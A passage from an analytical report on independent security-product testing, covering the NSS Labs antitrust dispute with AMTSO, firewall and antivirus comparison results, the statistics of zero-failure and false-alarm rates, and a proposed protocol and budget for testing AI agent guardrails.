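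The case against the other defendants continued. Some agreements are illegal under US antitrust law whatever their effects, and AMTSO argued that a statute protects standards bodies from this strict rule. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to assume that the statute covered AMTSO. The statute applies only to bodies that balance different interests, and AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department argued that if one group holds most of the votes, even a 70% majority may not reflect agreement between the groups. It did not say that a boycott had taken place. An article in Competition Policy International (2019) called the department's reading of the balance requirement too narrow.

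In August 2019 the court dismissed the complaint but gave NSS Labs about a month to amend it. The judge found no facts suggesting that AMTSO or ESET had joined a conspiracy, and ESET had voted against the Standard. The Standard was also voluntary, and NSS Labs was still running tests without following it. The judge left open whether AMTSO qualified for the special protection. The judge ruled on what the complaint alleged, so the decision didn't settle whether vendors had organised a boycott.

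NSS Labs dropped the case in December 2019 but kept the right to sue again. In its announcement, NSS Labs (2019) said AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced in its structure". An AMTSO board member called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit", according to TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*.

By then NSS Labs had also changed what it published. In its 2019 endpoint comparison, it hid the names of vendors with low scores or "Caution" ratings, a policy its new chief executive described as "promote, not demote". The policy may have reduced the risk of further lawsuits, but buyers need to know which products are weak at least as much as which are strong. If a product wasn't named, readers couldn't tell whether it had scored badly or hadn't been tested.

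NSS Labs closed in 2020 and later relaunched, with Phatak as chief executive again. In November 2025 it published firewall results with CyberRatings.org. NSS Labs (2026) now offers testing to both security vendors and companies that buy their products.

### Should vendors know about a test in advance?

The lawsuit was largely about a requirement in AMTSO's Standard that laboratories show vendors the test plan in advance. NSS Labs compared this to giving students the answers before an exam. A vendor that knows the plan can tune its product to the test.

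AMTSO argues in its defence that tests are more likely to be fair if the laboratory and the vendor discuss the product and the method. The Standard's foreword adds that unfair or opaque tests cost vendors money that they could spend on research. The Falcon result supports AMTSO's argument, since a check of the settings before the test might have revealed that prevention was off. But that check might not have happened even under the Standard, because CrowdStrike didn't want NSS Labs to test Falcon at all.

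SecureIQLab gave notice of the AI comparison on 23 March 2026 and planned to start the main tests on 18 May, according to AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). A vendor that updates its guardrail every week could release eight updates in that time. The plan describes all 32 scenarios in a sentence or two each. A vendor could see from the one about 16-digit numbers that its product should check whether a number is a valid card number before blocking it. Customers would benefit from that fix too. But a vendor might spend the eight weeks only on announced scenarios, and its score would then be little evidence of how its product handles attacks that the plan leaves out.

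To catch a mistake like the one in the Falcon test, a vendor needs to know the product's version, its settings and how the laboratory connected it, but not the attacks. SecureIQLab schedules a separate step for vendors to give feedback on the configuration, about two weeks before the attacks. A laboratory could keep that step and announce much less about the scenarios.

Even then, the vendor would know when the test was due and could give the laboratory's account special treatment for a few weeks. The Gujarat trial dealt with a similar problem by telling auditors that each reading had a 20% chance of a recheck, but not when the rechecks would happen.

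### Licences that forbid testing or publication

A laboratory that wants to test without the vendor's cooperation has to buy the product or borrow a customer's copy, and the licence may forbid both. NSS Labs alleged that vendors' terms banned comparative tests and stopped customers from letting a laboratory use their copies. The judge noted that NSS Labs hadn't alleged such a ban in ESET's licence or given specific facts showing that it had lost access to ESET's or Symantec's products. A licence can ban all testing, ban only tests by competitors, or allow tests but require the vendor's permission to publish the results.

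Allowing only good results to be published can mislead buyers more than banning publication completely. Suppose a laboratory tests ten guardrails, and each vendor allows publication only if its product scores above 80%. If only four score that high, buyers see four good results and may conclude that most guardrails work well.

If all buyers assumed that any product missing from the published results had scored badly, a vendor with 75% would want to publish to avoid being mistaken for one with 30%. A vendor with 70% would then want to publish too, and so on down the list. But this works only if buyers know which products the laboratory tested. If a non-disclosure agreement hides the test itself, buyers can't tell a vendor with a bad result from one that nobody has tested.

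Vendors have some legitimate concerns. A badly configured test can hurt sales unfairly, as NSS Labs in effect admitted, and a published flaw can help attackers before the vendor has fixed it. But neither problem requires giving the vendor a veto. SecureIQLab, for example, lets vendors dispute their results, and it reports newly discovered vulnerabilities to the vendor first, to allow time for a fix before publication.

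Contract clauses that restrict testing or publishing results matter most for hosted guardrails, because the vendor can end a test by closing the account. Open-source guardrails largely avoid the problem, since their licences let anyone run the software for any purpose. A large customer may be able to negotiate the right to test a guardrail and share the results. The best time to ask is before signing the contract, when the vendor still wants the sale.

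### When vendors leave a test

Vendors can avoid a voluntary test by declining to take part, without relying on a licence clause. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs a yearly evaluation of endpoint security products in which its staff imitate real groups of attackers. It publishes the results for each product but does not rank the vendors. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

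Techzine gives the number of participants in each year:

| Year | Participants |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 |
| 2023 | 29 |
| 2024 | 19 |
| 2025 | 11 |

All three companies said they wanted to concentrate on their products. SentinelOne (2025) also praised MITRE and said it hoped to keep working with the evaluation team. Palo Alto Networks (2025) said its product had detected 100% of the attack techniques in the previous two evaluations, and listed good results from two other testing organisations. An analyst quoted by SecurityWeek advised readers to distrust perfect scores, because a vendor that claims 100% is probably showing only part of its results, using unrealistic settings or treating the evaluation as a contest.

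MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, accepted that taking part requires a lot of work, but he also gave other explanations. He said his team makes the test harder each year and may have gone too far in 2025, and that MITRE had stopped holding a forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives. A product manager at another security company pointed out that in 2024 MITRE had started to record how many alerts each product raised, which makes it harder for a vendor to get a good result by flagging everything. A CrowdStrike engineer said the test had become "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of better security.

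It is hard to tell whether the vendors left because the test had become less useful or because it had become harder to do well in. A withdrawal isn't good evidence that a product is weak, since CrowdStrike missed the 2024 evaluation and returned the next year. But buyers could no longer compare three major products with the other 11. MITRE (2025) promised more dialogue with vendors for 2026, and Clancy planned to bring back the forum. These changes could make the test fairer, but they could also make it easier, since vendors take part voluntarily and the test can't be much tougher than they will accept.

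SecureIQLab's plan reduces this dependence, because the laboratory can buy a product if the vendor doesn't volunteer. A vendor that successfully asks to leave before its product is configured appears in the results as "Participant, not tested". However, vendors can make such requests until the dispute period ends, after they have seen their preliminary results. A vendor with a bad score could then try to use the plan's public-interest exception, though buyers would still see that a result exists.

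### The money behind today's AI tests

No vendor commissioned SecureIQLab's AI comparison, but one of the 18 candidates, F5, has also hired the laboratory for a test of its own. F5 reports that SecureIQLab ran 19,679 attack cases against its product AI Guardrails, in ten categories. F5's online summary gives five scores:

| Category | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Harmful content and bias | 99.7% |
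| Direct prompt injection | 99.3% |
| Leaks of sensitive data | 99% |
| Excessive agency (an agent going beyond its authority) | 98.7% |
| Unsafe outputs | 95.7% |

F5 says it had no part in designing or running the test. That rules out some kinds of influence, but F5 still chose the laboratory and advertised the result. Buyers can't know whether it would have advertised a score of 75%.

The large number of cases also makes the scores look more informative than they are. If the ten categories were equally large, each would have almost 2,000 cases, and the 99.3% would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for the choice of attacks and settings. The summary also gives no false positive rate.

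The commission also matters for the comparison, because SecureIQLab now has a reason not to disappoint F5. It won't necessarily treat F5 leniently, and it states that it knows of no conflict of interest in its choice of vendors. To keep its promise to disclose material conflicts, SecureIQLab should name in its final report the candidates that have paid it for other work. If F5 scored far below 99% on similar attacks in the comparison, readers would have less reason to suspect favouritism. A score near 99% could reflect either a good product or a lenient test.

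NSS Labs also has ties to vendors. F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails, supported its March 2026 white paper on testing them, according to *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026). F5 describes its contribution as technical expertise, so the support may not have included money. The white paper recommends independent tests, which NSS Labs sells, and the company announced its own test method for AI security products in April 2026.

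Vendors that help write a testing framework can steer it towards attacks that their products handle well. They also know a lot about how guardrails fail, so a framework written without them could be worse. In this case, the three companies compete with each other, so the paper is less likely to favour one of them. All three may still benefit from tests that suit large platforms better than small specialist products.

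Vendors' staff helped to write AMTSO's guidelines for agent products, which raises a similar question. Testers slightly outnumbered vendors' staff among the 14 contributors, so the group was more balanced than AMTSO's membership in 2019. But laboratories that depend on vendors for income do not represent buyers well, and at most one contributor was neither a tester nor on a vendor's staff.

Buyers would have more influence if they paid for some of the tests. If 200 companies shared the $360,000 cost in the earlier example, each would pay $1,800. But a company could refuse to pay and still read the results once they were public. NSS Labs avoided this by limiting its reports to paying subscribers, but then everyone else had to rely on what the vendors chose to advertise.

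## Whether scores separate good products from bad ones

Agent security products have almost no record of comparative test scores yet, but firewalls and antivirus software have a long one. In those tests, a large gap between products often came from a specific weakness. Buyers could learn much less from small gaps and perfect scores.

### Five failures among six certified firewalls

NSS Labs (2011) tested six firewalls, all certified by the testing company ICSA Labs and under the Common Criteria standard. Three stopped working during stability tests. Five mishandled an unusual way of opening a connection, which let an outside attacker pass as a trusted user inside the network. Only Check Point's firewall stopped this attack with its default settings.

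A buyer who compared certificates would have seen no difference between the six. In a blog post, NSS Labs (2011) described such certificates as minimum requirements for selling to the US government, not comprehensive assurance. NSS Labs sold its own tests, so it had an interest in saying this, but the vendors' reactions mostly support the finding. According to SecurityWeek's *Network Firewall Vendors Address TCP Split Handshake Vulnerability* (2011), three vendors issued patches and Juniper changed its default settings. Cisco at first said it couldn't reproduce the problem, but SecurityWeek's sources said it acknowledged the problem after NSS Labs demonstrated the attack again. Cisco then recommended a partial workaround.

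In CIO's *Firewall vendors challenge findings of NSS Labs report*, Fortinet reasonably objected that most of its customers used the firewall together with its other protections. NSS Labs clarified that Juniper and SonicWall had a defence that was off by default. "Five of six failed" therefore describes the default settings, and doesn't mean that five vendors had no defence.

The dispute was fairly easy to settle because the finding was specific enough that Cisco's engineers could go to the laboratory and watch the attack work. Nobody can check a score out of 100 that way. But within weeks the finding was no longer useful for comparing products, because NSS Labs had checked fixes from four of the five vendors by 6 May.

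### How a firewall that blocked 99% of exploits scored 46%

NSS Labs' *Enterprise Firewall Comparative Test Report* (2025) covers seven firewalls, which the company tested for the non-profit CyberRatings.org. The test used 11,311 malware samples, 3,326 exploits (attacks on known software flaws) and 5,752 variations of evasion techniques, which disguise an attack on its way through the firewall.

The published totals fit this formula:

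total = ½ × (malware blocked × malware evasion resistance + exploits blocked × exploit evasion resistance)

NSS Labs also multiplies by scores for routing, encryption and stability, but all seven products got 100% on those and on malware evasion resistance.

| Vendor | Malware blocked | Exploits blocked | Exploit evasion resistance | Total | False positive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | 99.28% | 99.91% | 100% | 99.59% | 99.36% |
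| Forcepoint | 99.94% | 99.13% | 100% | 99.53% | 92.11% |
| Versa | 99.01% | 99.85% | 100% | 99.43% | 99.64% |
| Juniper | 98.71% | 99.61% | 100% | 99.16% | 98.46% |
| Fortinet | 98.48% | 99.82% | 60% | 79.19% | 99.42% |
| Cisco | 77.49% | 92.99% | 40% | 57.34% | 80.31% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 92.74% | 99.37% | 0% | 46.37% | 99.67% |

Palo Alto Networks' firewall blocked almost every exploit, but it failed on evasions at two network layers. NSS Labs deducted 100 points for these failures, which reduced the exploit half of the score to zero. The final score of 46.37% is therefore half of the malware rate. It doesn't describe the risk from any actual attacker, because someone who sent ordinary exploits would nearly always fail, while someone who knew the right evasion could probably get most exploits through.

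The size of each deduction is NSS Labs' judgement, and it affects the ranking. If every deduction were half as large, Palo Alto Networks would score 71.2% and Cisco 71.3%. With no deductions, Palo Alto Networks would score 96.1% and Cisco 85.2%. NSS Labs has good reason to make the deductions large, because an attacker who finds one working disguise can reuse it with many exploits. Large deductions would also be justified for a guardrail if one way of wording a message gets many different instructions past it.

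Check Point led Forcepoint by 0.06 points at the top of the table, but that gap has a margin of error of about 0.18 points, even if all the samples are independent. They differ more clearly in what they missed. Check Point missed about 81 malware samples and three exploits, while Forcepoint missed about seven malware samples and 29 exploits. Forcepoint also wrongly blocked more legitimate traffic, which the total score does not count. NSS Labs therefore rated Forcepoint "Neutral" and rated Check Point, Versa and Juniper "Recommended".

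### What a better score on a retest means

Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had new versions ready within weeks. On 25 November, *CyberRatings.org and NSS Labs Announce Follow-On Enterprise Firewall Results* (2025) reported that Fortinet's total had risen to 99.24% and Palo Alto Networks' to 96.07%. Both products went from "Caution", the lowest rating, to "Recommended".

The retest shows that the fixes worked, and customers who installed the new versions were better protected. But it is weak evidence about how the firewalls would handle a disguise the vendors had not seen, because NSS Labs reused its earlier method and samples, and the vendors had been fixing the failures it had found. Palo Alto Networks also submitted a pre-release version, which NSS Labs accepts if the vendor schedules it for general release within 90 days.

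In 2011, Palo Alto Networks fixed the connection weakness about a week after the report and immediately earned a "Recommended" rating. In 2014, its firewall failed two NSS Labs security tests. Klarich (2014) wrote for the company in *Update on Recently Released 2014 NSS Next-Generation Firewall Comparative Analysis* that it had reproduced and fixed both failures, and an updated test gave it 92.5%. These good retest results didn't mean that the company's firewall would pass in 2025.

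The results of the five vendors in both the 2011 and the 2025 tests don't establish a pattern. Check Point handled the evasions both times, Juniper only in 2025, and Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks neither time. But two of the five passed in 2025, so Check Point would have had a 40% chance of being one of them if the passes had fallen at random.

NSS Labs' *When Firewalls Fail Gracefully* argues that a vendor's response matters more than the test result. A quick fix is valuable, but vendors may react faster to bad publicity than to a private report. NSS Labs told the affected vendors about the 2011 weakness in early February, and the fixes came after it published its findings in April.

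### The same vendors in different laboratories

Three recent firewall comparisons included Check Point, Fortinet, Juniper and Palo Alto Networks. SecureIQLab's *Advanced Cloud Firewall (ACFW) v1.6 CyberRisk Comparative Report* (2024) gives the figures for the first, and Futuriom's *CyberRatings* (2025) gives only a range for the second.

| Vendor | SecureIQLab, March 2024 | CyberRatings.org, April 2025 | NSS Labs, November 2025 |
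|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | 99.4% | 99.61–100% | 46.37% |
| Fortinet | 92.2% | 99.61–100% | 79.19% |
| Check Point | 82.1% | 99.61–100% | 99.59% |
| Juniper | 51.3% | 99.61–100% | 99.16% |

The two vendors that led in the first test were the bottom two of these four in the third. Using the 2024 ranking to predict the 2025 one would have been less accurate than guessing, although four vendors are too few to show that this would usually happen.

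Much of the difference has ordinary explanations. The first two tests covered virtual firewalls in the cloud, while NSS Labs tested physical devices. The products had also changed, and the laboratories used different attacks. Cisco did badly in both later tests (54.5% and 57.34%), but NSS Labs and CyberRatings.org work together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated laboratories.

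A laboratory can also change its own test. Inside Cybersecurity reports that CyberRatings.org used 522 exploits and no evasions when it tested the cloud providers' built-in firewalls in November 2024. When it added evasions in April 2025, some built-in firewalls from Amazon, Google and Microsoft scored 0%. A year earlier, SecureIQLab had given Amazon's firewall 45.8% and Microsoft's 57.3%.

SonicWall's results are even harder to reconcile. The company advertises a score of 100% in every threat category for two years running in tests under NetSecOPEN, a network security testing programme. Security MEA's *SonicWall Named a Leader and Fast Mover for Enterprise Firewalls* reports that in the 2025 test, run by the University of New Hampshire, SonicWall's firewall stopped all 1,380 public exploits, 180 private ones, 3,809 malware samples and 19 evasions. But SonicWall scored 66.8% in SecureIQLab's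 2024 test. The NetSecOPEN figures are for a physical device and SecureIQLab's are for a virtual one, so both could be accurate. Still, a buyer who saw only SonicWall's advertising would not suspect that a laboratory had found so many gaps in a related product.

Even laboratories that use the same word may measure different things. In SecureIQLab's next cloud test, which ran from July to October 2025, Palo Alto Networks' virtual firewall scored 100% on "advanced evasion techniques". NSS Labs tested the company's physical firewall that summer and gave it 0% for resistance to exploit evasions. SecureIQLab's evasions included encrypted attacks, misuse of legitimate system tools and malware that keeps changing its code. NSS Labs found failures in how the firewall handled lower-level network traffic. A vendor can truthfully advertise the 100% score, but it isn't evidence against the failures NSS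 Labs found.

### Two sets of figures for one test

SecureIQLab's second cloud test also shows why buyers should check which version of a result they are reading. In a press release dated 19 March 2026, SecureIQLab (2026) gave scores from 36.3% to 98.5%, with an average of 66.7%. Its *ACFW v2.0 CyberRisk Validation Comparative Report* page gives an average of 64.55% and a spread of 54 points. Palo Alto Networks (2026) reports its own top score as 99.07%, and BriefGlance's *Cloud Firewalls Have a 54-Point Security Gap, Landmark Study Finds* (2026) gives the lowest score as 44.81%.

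SecureIQLab doesn't seem to have explained the difference. A typing error in one number can't account for it, because the highest score, the lowest score and the average all differ. Removing a product can't account for it by itself either. According to the report page, 11 of the 12 products completed testing, but dropping the weakest one would raise the average, and the average is lower in the second set. If the same products came first and last in both sets, the others must have lost about 3.5 points each on average.

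The averages for evasions, compliance and ease of operation are the same in both sets. This suggests that SecureIQLab rescored some of the other threats or changed how it combined the results, though that is a guess. The BriefGlance article carries the same date as the press release, so the second set may not be a later correction.

Both sets of results show a very large gap between the best and worst products, but a change of a few points could reverse the order of two products in the middle. To help readers choose between the two sets, SecureIQLab would need to say which figures are final and what changed. John Hawes, now AMTSO's chief operating officer, said in the press release that "every detail of this methodology is published", but a published method doesn't help readers make that choice.

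### Ranks that chance could reverse

Business antivirus products now score so high that tests often can't separate the leaders. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) reports on 16 products that the laboratory tested between March and June. Kaspersky, Bitdefender and Elastic each stopped all but one of 400 real-world attacks, a score of 99.8%.

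To see how precise that score is, a reader can use a standard formula, the Wilson interval. If a product stops a share *p* of *n* attacks, the 95% range for its true rate is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 399 out of 400, the range is from 98.6% to 99.96%. The simpler formula *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) works badly this close to 100%, giving an impossible upper limit of 100.2%.

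All the products faced the same attacks, so a reader can compare two of them more precisely by counting only the attacks that one stopped and the other missed. Suppose product A missed one attack that product B stopped, and B missed seven that A stopped. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. If B missed eight instead of seven, the probability would be about 4%. So a product would need to miss about eight attacks, for a score of 98.0%, before chance was unlikely to explain why it scored below the leaders.

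Even that standard is too lenient for comparing a whole table of products. Sixteen products form 120 pairs, so up to six pairs could look different by that standard even if all the products were equally good. If all 16 stopped 99% of attacks and their misses were independent, then in a typical test of 400 attacks the best would miss one and the worst would miss eight. A magazine could then rank them from 99.8% down to 98.0%, although the order would be entirely due to luck.

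The differences in AV-Comparatives' separate malware test are equally small. Elastic detected all 1,000 samples, while Avast and Norton each missed about two. Another laboratory, AV-TEST (2026), gave business products from Acronis and AhnLab the maximum of 6 for protection, performance and usability in August, so its scores do not separate them.

AV-Comparatives' award has the opposite weakness, because 15 of the 16 products earned it. The pass mark in the real-world test is 90%, so a product that missed 40 of the 400 attacks could get the same award as one that missed a single attack. That difference would be far too large to be due to chance, since the range of uncertainty for a score of 90% is about 87% to 93%.

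### What zero successes can prove

Tests of agents need one more formula, for the case in which no attack succeeds. If each attack has a chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

SonicWall's firewall, for example, scored 100% by stopping all 19 evasions in its test, but as many as 15% of similar evasions could still get through. For its 3,809 malware samples, the upper limit on the share that gets through is only 0.08%.

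The formula assumes the attempts are independent, but repeated runs of one attack usually aren't. In the test Anthropic commissioned for Claude Code's auto mode, 72 scenarios run ten times each produced no successful attacks. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper limit would be 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent results, and the limit would be 4.2%.

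Most tests fall between these extremes. Let *m* be the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* the correlation between runs of the same scenario. *ρ* is 0 if those runs are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always agree. The results are then worth roughly as much as this number of independent runs:

effective number = total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Effective number of runs | Upper limit after zero successes |
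|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

Testers can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no successes, because all its results are identical. They have to use other data, such as baseline runs with the product switched off. If *ρ* is 0.5, running each of the 72 scenarios 20 times instead of ten would raise the effective number only from 131 to 137. Spending the same money on 72 new scenarios, run ten times each, would raise it to 262.

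Firewall tests have the same problem. Check Point stopped all 5,752 evasion variations in NSS Labs' test, which would put an upper limit of 0.05% on its miss rate if the variations were independent. But they belong to only 53 categories, and counting each category once raises the limit to about 5.5%.

SecureIQLab's comparison of AI security products will have 24 attack scenarios and eight harmless ones. A product that handles all of them correctly could still miss up to 12% of similar attack scenarios and wrongly block up to 31% of similar harmless ones. Running each scenario more times would make its result more reliable but wouldn't do much to narrow those ranges.

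These limits are also valid only if the tester drew the scenarios at random from a larger collection. Nobody has a complete collection of attacks on agents, so the limits don't apply to new kinds of attack.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A precise detection rate can still mislead buyers about daily use. In the earlier email example, ten in 10,000 messages were attacks. With only one attack in 10,000 messages, the same detector, with 99% detection and 1% false positives, would still raise about 100 false alarms.

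If *a* is the share of items that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*ad* ÷ (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

With these figures, just under 1% of alarms are correct. If a laboratory ran the same detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless items, 99% of its alarms would be correct. A laboratory that reports only the share of correct alarms is therefore mostly reporting how many attacks it put in the test.

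Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change the number of alarms. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1%, the figure Lakera tells buyers to expect, would leave ten false alarms for each real one. Reducing that to one false alarm for each real one would require a rate of about 0.01%.

By the 3/*n* rule, a tester needs 30,000 harmless items with no false alarms to show that the false alarm rate is below 0.01%. NSS Labs used about 6,500 legitimate samples, which is a lot for a laboratory test. Even if a firewall had let every one through, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 0.046%, or more than four false alarms per attack in this example. An email assistant that handles 10,000 messages a day reaches 30,000 in three days, so the buyer can collect this evidence faster than most laboratories. Many of those messages would be near copies, though, and a newsletter sent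 to 500 employees counts as little more than one message.

The rate of one attack in 10,000 is an assumption, and real attacks probably arrive in bursts. The harm from a false alarm also varies. An extra line in a log matters little, but if the product holds back a customer's order each time, 100 false alarms a day could lead the company to switch the product off.

### How one total hides these problems

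Suppose a laboratory scores guardrails by averaging the detection rate with the share of harmless items they let through.

| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless items passed | 95% | 99% |
| Total score | 97% | 97% |
| False alarms per 10,000 harmless items | 500 | 100 |
| Attacks missed per 1,000 | 10 | 50 |

Buyers can't tell from the total which guardrail suits them. A bank whose assistant can make payments might accept 500 false alarms to miss fewer attacks, while a company whose assistant only sorts newsletters would probably choose guardrail B.

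A total score can also hide a serious weakness if the test includes few attacks that exploit it. SonicWall's firewall faced 5,388 attacks across four categories, and only 19 were evasions. If it had missed all 19 and stopped everything else, it would still have scored 99.6% on a total that counted every attack equally. Under NSS Labs' formula, having no resistance to exploit evasions would have cut the score to 50%.

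The total also makes the evidence look equally strong for every category of attack. With no misses in 5,388 attacks, the upper limit on the overall miss rate is 0.06%, but almost all of that precision comes from the malware and exploits. The limit for evasions is 15%. A buyer can see this difference only if the laboratory publishes the number of attacks in each category.

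## Requirements for a trustworthy test of agent security products

A laboratory can show how many attacks it ran in each category by adding a column to its report. Most other problems in past tests are harder to fix because the laboratory has to plan for them before testing starts. Ten steps would deal with most of these problems. Testers have already used many of the steps on firewalls, antivirus software or AI models, but no published plan for testing agent security products includes all ten.

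### Preparing the test

The laboratory first writes down what the vendor claims, in a form that a test could prove false. "Stops prompt injection" is too vague. A better claim would be "prevents at least 95% of attempts to make an email assistant send out a confidential attachment, and delays at most 1% of ordinary outgoing mail". Without a precise claim, a vendor could dismiss a bad result by saying that the product is sold for some other purpose. The laboratory can use the same list of claims for all products and print "not claimed" next to any that a vendor doesn't make, so that vendors can't get an easier test by claiming little.

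Next, the laboratory buys the product anonymously and in the same way as most customers, so that the vendor can't prepare a special copy or account. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) relies on disclosure instead. A vendor that formally joins a test must sign a statement about any material difference between the tested product and the one that typical users get. It must also disclose features that treat files differently because of names that testers use. These rules would have covered what Qihoo and Tencent did. But a vendor that declines to join formally doesn't have to disclose anything, and the laboratory may still test its product.

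If a laboratory buys a product anonymously, the vendor can't check the account's settings. A wrong setting spoiled NSS Labs' test of CrowdStrike's Falcon. The laboratory can open a second account in its own name, copy the settings to it and ask the vendor to check them.

The laboratory also records the time of every run and the versions and settings of the product, the model and the agent. Otherwise nobody can tell later which versions and settings produced the score. If a hosted guardrail changes halfway through the test, the times at least show which results came before the change.

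The laboratory then runs every attack with the product off, on at least three agents that use different models. Without these baseline runs, a product can get credit for stopping attacks that the model would have refused anyway. AMTSO's draft guidelines warn against choosing attacks that fit one model or one agent too closely, but they don't set a minimum number of agents.

The laboratory also uses baseline runs to choose which attacks to keep, and this can bias the result. Suppose it runs each candidate attack ten times and keeps those that succeed at least three times. An attack with a true success rate of 20% has a 32% chance of passing. Those that pass will have succeeded in 35% of their runs on average. If every attack in the set were like this, a product that did nothing would appear to cut the success rate from 35% to 20%, a reduction of 43%. To avoid this, the laboratory can use the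 first baseline only to choose attacks and calculate the reduction from a second baseline, run after the main test.

### Running the attacks

The laboratory should test all the products against the same sealed set of new attacks during the same few days, so that no vendor can train on the attacks first and the laboratory can't swap them afterwards. It should keep some attacks in reserve in case it finds a mistake and has to repeat part of the test.

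Human attackers then spend the same number of working days trying to break each product. This phase exposes products that stop only previously written attacks. It comes after the sealed set because days of failed attacks could reveal to the vendor that the account belongs to a laboratory.

Suppose the budget is ten person-days per product and the laboratory hires 12 attackers for 18 products. Each attacker could spend five days on each of three products. Two people would then attack every product, and the phase would take three weeks. Two people are too few to even out differences in the attackers' skill, so the laboratory should report broad results, such as "broken within a day", and not rank the products by this phase.

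The agents also do ordinary work throughout the test, so that a product can't score well by blocking everything. If this work runs through the anonymous account, it also makes the account look more like a customer's. Some of the ordinary tasks should resemble attacks. AMTSO's examples include an analyst exporting many records to an approved destination and a developer asking for a scan for exposed passwords. The laboratory should report results for these tasks separately from those for everyday tasks.

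AMTSO also suggests measuring ordinary work with the product off, with it only monitoring, and with blocking or approval requests switched on. Comparing the results would show a buyer how much delay comes from scanning and how much from waiting for someone to approve an action.

### Disputes, expiry dates and retests

Vendors see their results before publication and can challenge them, so the laboratory can correct its mistakes. AMTSO's Standard makes disputes optional and allows a laboratory to offer them only to clients that pay for extra consultancy. If a laboratory wrongly recorded 2% of each product's results as failures, a vendor that paid could have those errors corrected and score two percentage points higher than an equally good rival that didn't. Every vendor should therefore be able to dispute results free of charge.

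Even when disputes are free, they push scores up, because no vendor challenges a mistake in its favour. The laboratory can reduce this bias by rechecking a random sample of undisputed results.

SecureIQLab says it will not change the results of its AI test after it publishes the final reports. That rule protects the laboratory from pressure, but it could also leave a proven error in place. It would be better to publish a dated correction when an error is proven.

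The report should have an expiry date, so that a vendor can't advertise an old score for a product that has since changed. Six months would be reasonable for a hosted guardrail, which may have had about 26 weekly updates by then. A laboratory that sells marketing rights can enforce the date by ending the licence then. This might increase its income, since a vendor would need a new result to keep advertising.

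Finally, the laboratory retests some products at random times, to catch any that performed well only while the vendor expected a test. If it picks six of the 18 products at random each quarter, each product has about an 80% chance of being retested within a year.

A laboratory could apparently run surprise retests under AMTSO's Standard by giving notice once a quarter and then retesting on any day in that quarter. Vendors must get at least five business days' notice, but the 2019 version lets a laboratory announce a range of up to three months for the start date, and one plan can cover several tests. A vendor that wanted to give the laboratory special treatment would have to keep it up for the whole quarter.

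### What existing methods include

The table compares these steps with three existing methods. The AMTSO column combines the June 2026 draft of AMTSO's guidelines for agent products with its 2019 Standard. AMTSO has since adopted newer versions of both. NSS Labs publishes only a short summary of its method, so a step marked "not stated" may still be part of its tests.

| Step | AMTSO | SecureIQLab | NSS Labs |
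|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Buy anonymously | No | Partly | Not stated |
| Record versions | Yes | Partly | Not stated |
| Run baselines on several agents | Partly | No | Not stated |
| Use a sealed set | No | Partly | Partly |
| Give attackers equal budgets | No | Partly | Not stated |
| Run ordinary tasks | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Hear disputes | Optional | Yes | Not stated |
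| Set an expiry date | No | No | Not stated |
| Retest at random | No | No | Not stated |

SecureIQLab may buy a product without the vendor's help, but vendors still know about the test. It promises to document any change from the default settings, though its plan doesn't mention recording versions. It keeps the exact attacks out of the plan but doesn't publish fingerprints that would prove they stayed the same. It also doesn't say how long its human attackers spend on each product.

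NSS Labs (2026) tests documented features and withholds some attacks from vendors. According to NSS Labs' *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security*, testing has begun and the final reports are due later in 2026. Those reports could fill many of the blanks in the table.

None of the three mentions an expiry date, random retests or equal budgets for attackers. An expiry date would be the easiest to add, because it costs the laboratory almost nothing. Equal budgets are expensive, mainly because of the attackers' wages.

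### What one round would cost

Testing 18 products on the sealed set of 200 attack scenarios, with ten repetitions each, takes 36,000 runs on one agent. Baseline runs before and after the test add another 4,000.

The cost of a run depends on how much text the model reads and writes. Suppose the agent calls the model ten times per run, and each time the model reads 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) and writes 500. At assumed prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a run costs

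100,000 × $5/1,000,000 + 5,000 × $25/1,000,000 = $0.625

The estimate below also assumes that a skilled attacker or test designer costs $1,500 a day. Writing and checking takes half a day for each attack scenario and another 50 days for 1,000 ordinary tasks. Each agent does every ordinary task once with each product and twice with no product.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on one agent | 40,000 runs | $25,000 |
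| The same attacks on two more agents | 80,000 runs | $50,000 |
| Ordinary tasks on three agents | 60,000 runs | $37,500 |
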